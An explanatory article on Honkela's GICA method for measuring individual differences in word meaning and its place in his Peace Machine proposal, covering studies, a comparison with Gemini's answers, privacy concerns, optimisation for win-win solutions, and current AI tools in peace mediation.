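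Durstewitz also tested whether people of similar age have similar associations with 25 social, political and economic concepts. They did for ten, most clearly for "ethnicity", "education" and "society". For 25 concepts about climate and ecology, distance from the equator predicted differences in six, including "insect" and "hail". None of the correlations was much above 0.20. If older participants appear on one side of a GICA map, there may be a generational difference, but age will usually explain little of any one person's position.

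The same paper also compares people's answers with a language model's. Durstewitz gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, the association task twenty times for each of 25 sensitive concepts, on subjects such as violence, discrimination and mental health. For 22 of the concepts, the model's answers were on average closer to people's answers than people's answers were to each other. For "suicide" they were further away, and for "gender" and "addiction" there was no clear difference. The distances between people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between the model's own answers.

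On a GICA map, such a model would sit near the middle of the people, much like the pooled row for Anna and Ben. Comparing how much the answers vary is less informative. Twenty answers from one model are more like one person answering twenty times than like twenty people, so they should vary less. To find out whether language models as a whole narrow the range of meanings, a researcher would need to compare many models, or many differently instructed copies of one.

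### Proposed uses and actual uses

The 2012 paper proposed using GICA for practical purposes such as teaching mixed audiences, public planning, participatory design (in which future users help to design a product or service), resolving conflicts, and solving environmental problems. It also suggested using the method to help different professions and disciplines communicate, to develop products, to merge organisations, and to improve how the semantic web, a web of data that machines can interpret, represents knowledge. The two demonstrations and the 2014 survey study are research applications and don't put any of these proposals into practice.

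Some related work came closer to practical use without using the full method. Aalto University lists a 2008 study in which Anna-Mari Rusanen, Otto Lappi, Honkela and Mikael Nederström used self-organizing maps to visualise the conceptions that philosophy students brought to their studies. A teacher could use such a map to see what conceptions a class starts with. Mari-Sanna Paukkeri, Marja Ollikainen and Honkela later developed a way to assess how difficult a document is for a particular user, which also takes individual differences into account. Honkela's slides for the 2013 workshop on conceptual change include a self-organizing map of the workshop's participants.

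No GICA study appears to have tested whether seeing a map improves mutual understanding, the benefit named in the 2010 report's subtitle. The presidents' study could not test this because its subjects did not take part. The ratings from Vierumäki show how people understood the concepts, but not what they learned from one another.

A map that reveals a hidden disagreement may not automatically help. In his 2013 talk, Honkela showed part of Merenluoto and Lehtinen's (2004) model of conceptual change, in which people with an illusion of understanding feel highly certain and become less sensitive to signs that something is wrong, much like people in a false agreement. Conflict can reduce their certainty, but it may leave them with lasting tension and no new understanding. Similarly, two departments that learn before a merger that they mean different things by "quality" may write a clearer agreement,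 or they may trust each other less.

A good test would have to separate the effect of the map from that of the conversation around it, because people who spend an hour discussing a word will probably understand each other better even without a map. Researchers could give some pairs their own map and others only the same amount of time to talk, and then ask each person to predict which new cases the other would call "fair". If the pairs with maps predicted better, the maps would have helped. Asking them again a month later would show whether the benefit lasted.

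## What GICA contributes to the Peace Machine

In 2014 Honkela learned that he had incurable brain cancer, and he decided to spend his remaining time on something that would serve the greater good. He wrote *Rauhankone* (2017), a book on the Peace Machine whose Finnish subtitle means "an AI researcher's testament". According to *Peace Machine*, a summary by the book's literary agency, Ahlback Agency, the book explains how AI could promote mutual understanding, give people insight into their emotions and foster justice.

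According to a Finnish reader's blog post, *Merry Christmas, cyborgs* (2017), Honkela thought machine translation handled only the plain information in what people say, and he wanted computers to go deeper. He proposed consulting millions or even hundreds of millions of people at once and having computers analyse the "minutes". He also wanted digital assistants to help individuals communicate and control their anger.

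Two years after the book, *Co-Operation as an Asymmetric Form of Human-Computer Creativity* (Hämäläinen and Honkela, 2019) divided the proposal into three areas: improved communication, understanding emotions, and improving societal conditions. The Peace Machine would be many applications rather than one machine. They would support peace negotiations between "any two or more people", not mainly between diplomats. Someone could use an application to rehearse a difficult conversation, to get help during it, or to analyse it afterwards. For example, an application might suggest saying that the bin is quite smelly instead of ordering someone to take it out.

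Before the book came out, Honkela said in the University of Helsinki article *A learning machine as a messenger of peace* that the technology for most of the machine's parts basically existed already. He expected it to take a hundred years or so to work out how to build the machine in practice and how to persuade people to accept it.

### From a dispute about "fair" to meaning negotiation

Honkela's example in that article is a dispute in which one person feels that something is fair and the other doesn't. They may agree about the matter but mean different things by "fair", in which case the disagreement is false. He proposed a machine that would listen to everything people say, read everything they write, and slowly learn what each of them means by each word. The Finnish Institute in Japan, describing the same idea, calls these meanings "individual and context dependent". The SOC tensor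 records both kinds of variation because it has a separate value for each person and each context.

Some words are easier to compare than others. Hämäläinen and Honkela contrast "fair" and "beautiful" with "orange" and "expensive", for which a researcher can compare the limits or distributions of people's interpretations. "Expensive" has a natural scale, the price. If a person's threshold varies a little from day to day around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ, the chance that the person calls a price p expensive is

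P = Φ((p − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose Anna's threshold for a restaurant lunch averages €12 and Ben's €18, each with a standard deviation of €2. Anna will then call a €15 lunch expensive 93% of the time and Ben 7% of the time. A machine that knew these two thresholds could predict their quarrel over the bill.

The meaning of "fair" can't be tied to a number such as a price, so for that word the machine would need something like Anna's and Ben's GICA ratings. GICA maps the difference between them, but a person or program then has to raise it with Anna and Ben and help them deal with it.

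Honkela called this work meaning negotiation, although he did not always use the term in the same way. In *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat*, published a few months before his death in 2020, he used it for the study of how interpretations differ between individuals. GICA is part of meaning negotiation in that broad sense. He wrote that meaning negotiation had become one of the Peace Machine's central areas of development, alongside emotions and society, and had become more feasible as more data on language and its contexts became available.

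Hämäläinen and Honkela describe one way a conversation system might start such a negotiation, which is to guide a speaker to be unclear on purpose. This leaves room for helpful interpretations or reveals that the two sides don't share the meaning of a key term. The technique is risky because negotiators sometimes choose vague wording so that both sides can sign, which produces a false agreement. The University of Helsinki article lists fewer arguments over what an agreement means among the machine's expected benefits, so a system that encouraged vagueness would also have to make sure that someone cleared it up before the signing.

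### How much of the Peace Machine is GICA?

GICA fits the communication area closely, but calling it the technical core of the whole proposal would be an exaggeration. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 essay names it. The 2019 paper says that adapting to each user's language and concepts could greatly improve communication, but calls this a hypothesis that needs testing in various settings. Meaning negotiation needs some way to measure differences in meaning, and Honkela's own group had developed GICA to do this, though a later system could use another method.

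The rest of the Peace Machine proposal needs technology other than GICA. Honkela told the University of Helsinki that the machine might have five to seven elements, including models of human emotion and a search for solutions that suit several parties. GICA could show that one person links "respect" to obedience and another to being listened to, but it could not detect that one of them is about to get angry.

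GICA could be more useful in the mass consultations. A government that asks ten million people whether they want a fair pension system has the same problem as the pollster who asked about "fitness", because people may understand "fair" differently. It could add a short set of ratings to find out how they understand the word.

Honkela also wrote in the 2020 essay that machine learning cannot straightforwardly derive laws and moral principles from human behaviour, and that traditional rule-based AI isn't sufficient either, because the relation between rules and the world is too complicated. He still hoped that AI could help the principles of the UN's declaration of human rights take hold more widely. GICA can measure what people in fifty countries mean by "dignity", but even if most of them linked the word mainly to family honour, that would not settle what the law should protect.

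### What a working system would need

A GICA study measures a small number of words once, while Honkela's machine would have to continuously process everything a person says. Suppose someone speaks 15,000 words a day and one in 20,000 is "fair". The word would come up about five times a week, so collecting thirty uses would take nearly six weeks, and thirty is still few when spread over many contexts. Rarer words would take years, and the person might change their mind in the meantime. This is presumably why Honkela wanted the machine to hear and read everything.

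Detecting a difference during a conversation is harder than finding it on a map afterwards. Suppose a person has 200 exchanges a day that contain a tracked word, and four of them hide a real misunderstanding. A detector that catches 90% of the misunderstandings and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other exchanges would give about thirteen alerts a day, nearly ten of them false. Most people would soon switch it off. The system could instead alert people only when a conversation is going badly, since real misunderstandings are probably more common then, but it would miss false agreements, in which everyone is content.

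The system also has to choose how to tell people. Anna may be relieved to hear "You and Ben mean different things by *fair*", or she may take it as an accusation that she doesn't know her own language. Hämäläinen and Honkela suggest that the machine could mediate in some conflicts and take a more active, leading role in others. They warn that an abrupt change of topic might offer a way out of a heated discussion but can also come across as an insult. They also concede that computers still had difficulty taking the non-linguistic context into account as people do, and whether an interruption is welcome depends largely on that context.

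Language models have made some of this easier, because Anna and Ben can now answer a model's questions about what they mean by "fair", without weeks of counting their words first. But without a record of each person's answers, the model would probably apply something close to an average meaning, as Durstewitz's comparison suggests.

### Privacy and consent

A machine that hears everything threatens privacy. Honkela called the loss of privacy "a disadvantage", but argued that people already let social media analyse them, so the right incentives could probably solve the problem.

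This reply is weak. It shows that people will give up some privacy in return for something they want, but posts, unlike kitchen quarrels, are things people have chosen to publish. It also overlooks the other people in the kitchen. If Anna accepts the incentive and Ben doesn't, a machine that records her conversations will still record his half of them. Excluding his half from the analysis wouldn't help much, because the machine needs data on what he means to identify where the two differ.

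The data could also be used to create false agreement on a large scale, the opposite of their purpose. Anyone who knows what each voter means by "fair" can promise each of them a fair tax in terms that the voter will like. Hämäläinen and Honkela describe their system's task as persuasive and want it to be able to catch people "off guard" when they have closed their minds to the other side. They did not design it to deceive, but the same ability would be useful to a campaign manager. So each person would need to be able to see who uses their record and for what, and to delete it.

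A more modest version would avoid most of these problems. Two business partners could rate the ten most important words in their contract before signing it, look at the differences together and then destroy the ratings. This is close to an ordinary GICA questionnaire. It requires no eavesdropping, and both people know what they have agreed to, but it would not catch misunderstandings that nobody thought to look for, which Honkela hoped to do.

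### Conflicts over interests and values

Many conflicts would continue even if everyone used words the same way. Two villages that need water from the same river may understand each other perfectly and still fight over it. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, distinguishes "objective" causes of conflict, such as poverty and military aggression, from "subjective" ones, such as the parties' narratives and their stances on an issue. GICA applies only to some of the subjective causes, because people can understand each other and still hold opposed stances.

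Notes from peace talks in Yemen show how the two kinds of dispute can mix. *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter, 2022) includes an anonymised exchange about the presidency. One representative wanted to limit the powers of the executive and transfer many of them to local and provincial bodies. Another rejected a presidential council because every earlier one had failed and war had followed, but agreed that the monopolisation of the presidency was a problem. The two may have been closer than they sounded, but agreeing on what "council" means would not settle who controls security and reconstruction.

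For such cases, Honkela's design had a separate part, multi-objective optimisation, which the machine would use to look for win-win solutions. The method discards every option that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. Suppose Anna and Ben have €6,000 to divide and only one of them can take July off. July is worth €1,000 to Anna and €200 to Ben. If they split the money equally and toss a coin for July, Anna can expect €3,500 in value and Ben €3,100. If Anna instead takes July and gives Ben €400 of her share, she gets €3,600 in value and he gets €3,400, so both gain.

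The method works here because Anna and Ben care about July to different degrees. Once Anna has July, changing the split further only moves money from one to the other. The optimiser can list the remaining options but can't determine which is fair, so Anna and Ben have to decide. That brings them back to the word "fair", where they started, and GICA could at least show them whether they mean the same thing by it.

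Conflicts of values are even harder, because the calculation requires each side to assign a number to every outcome. Someone who believes a holy site can't be traded for anything will refuse to give it a number, and any number the machine makes up for them will misrepresent their view.

### AI in mediation since Honkela's proposal

The project that draws most openly on Honkela's book is an art installation by the Finnish group Ekho Collective, presented in Oulu2026's *Layers in the Peace Machine*. It is on show at Oulu City Hall from January to December 2026, and its online part opened in September 2025. Visitors contribute a memory of peace and examine it in relation to other people's memories (Oulu2026, 2025). This resembles GICA in that people see their own understanding of "peace" among other people's, but the installation is meant to prompt reflection and does not measure anything.

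Professional mediators have meanwhile begun to use AI for their own needs. In Yemen, Arana-Catania and colleagues worked with an organisation that supported the UN envoy's efforts by mediating in informal talks. They had 177,789 words of notes from fourteen dialogue sessions in 2018 and 2019. They met regularly with the mediators to develop tools that sort the text into set categories, find underlying issues, and measure how far apart the parties' positions are on a topic. The mediators wanted to know, for instance, whether the parties had moved closer to consensus over time.

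These "party distances" look like GICA's distances between subjects, but they compare positions rather than meanings. Two parties could score as far apart because they want different things or because they use different words for the same thing, so the researchers recommend checking the results against other sources. Adding GICA's word counts would not have been easy. If ten people had spoken equally in those sessions, each would have contributed about 18,000 words, little more than a day's talk by the estimate above. The notes were also not verbatim, so some word choices may be the note-taker's. Ratings would suit such talks better if the parties were willing to give them.

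No one tested the Yemen tools in live talks during the project. The negotiations stopped around the time the project ended, and the mediators could only judge the tools on the previous two years of data. Material for further studies is scarce because participants in peace talks usually keep their records confidential, if they make any.

Other tools collect or display opinions. According to Monocle, the Finnish mediation organisation CMI used the AI-powered tool Remesh to learn about women's priorities for peace talks in Sudan. In Yemen, it used the platform Inclus to show political groups where they agreed and disagreed, to help build consensus. Honkela's group had a similar use in mind for GICA's maps, though Inclus could miss a false agreement.

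A chatbot that gives advice can also reflect its maker's views. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) examined Akord, a language model for peace processes, and found that its recommendations reflected the worldview of CDI, the organisation that made it. CDI favours "political accommodation", which relies on power sharing and compromise. Critics say that in Sudan this approach encouraged armed groups to fight their way to the negotiating table. The Bureau also found that a model trained on past peace agreements tends to recommend approaches that have already failed. Akord's training data are public, so critics can at least inspect them. A Peace Machine that proposes fair solutions would raise the same problem, because it would need some notion of fairness, which its users may not share.

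Hirblinger points out that knowledge produced by AI matters little unless the people in a peace process accept and use it, and he recommends studying mediators and machines as a joint system. Speakers at a Finnish forum in September 2026 raised a related difficulty, described in the University of Oulu's *AI, trust and peace in a changing geopolitical landscape* as a tension between fast, AI-driven processes and the slower work of building relationships. A program could compare Anna's and Ben's ratings in less than a second, but Ben might need months to trust Anna enough to tell her why he gave equal shares a 1.
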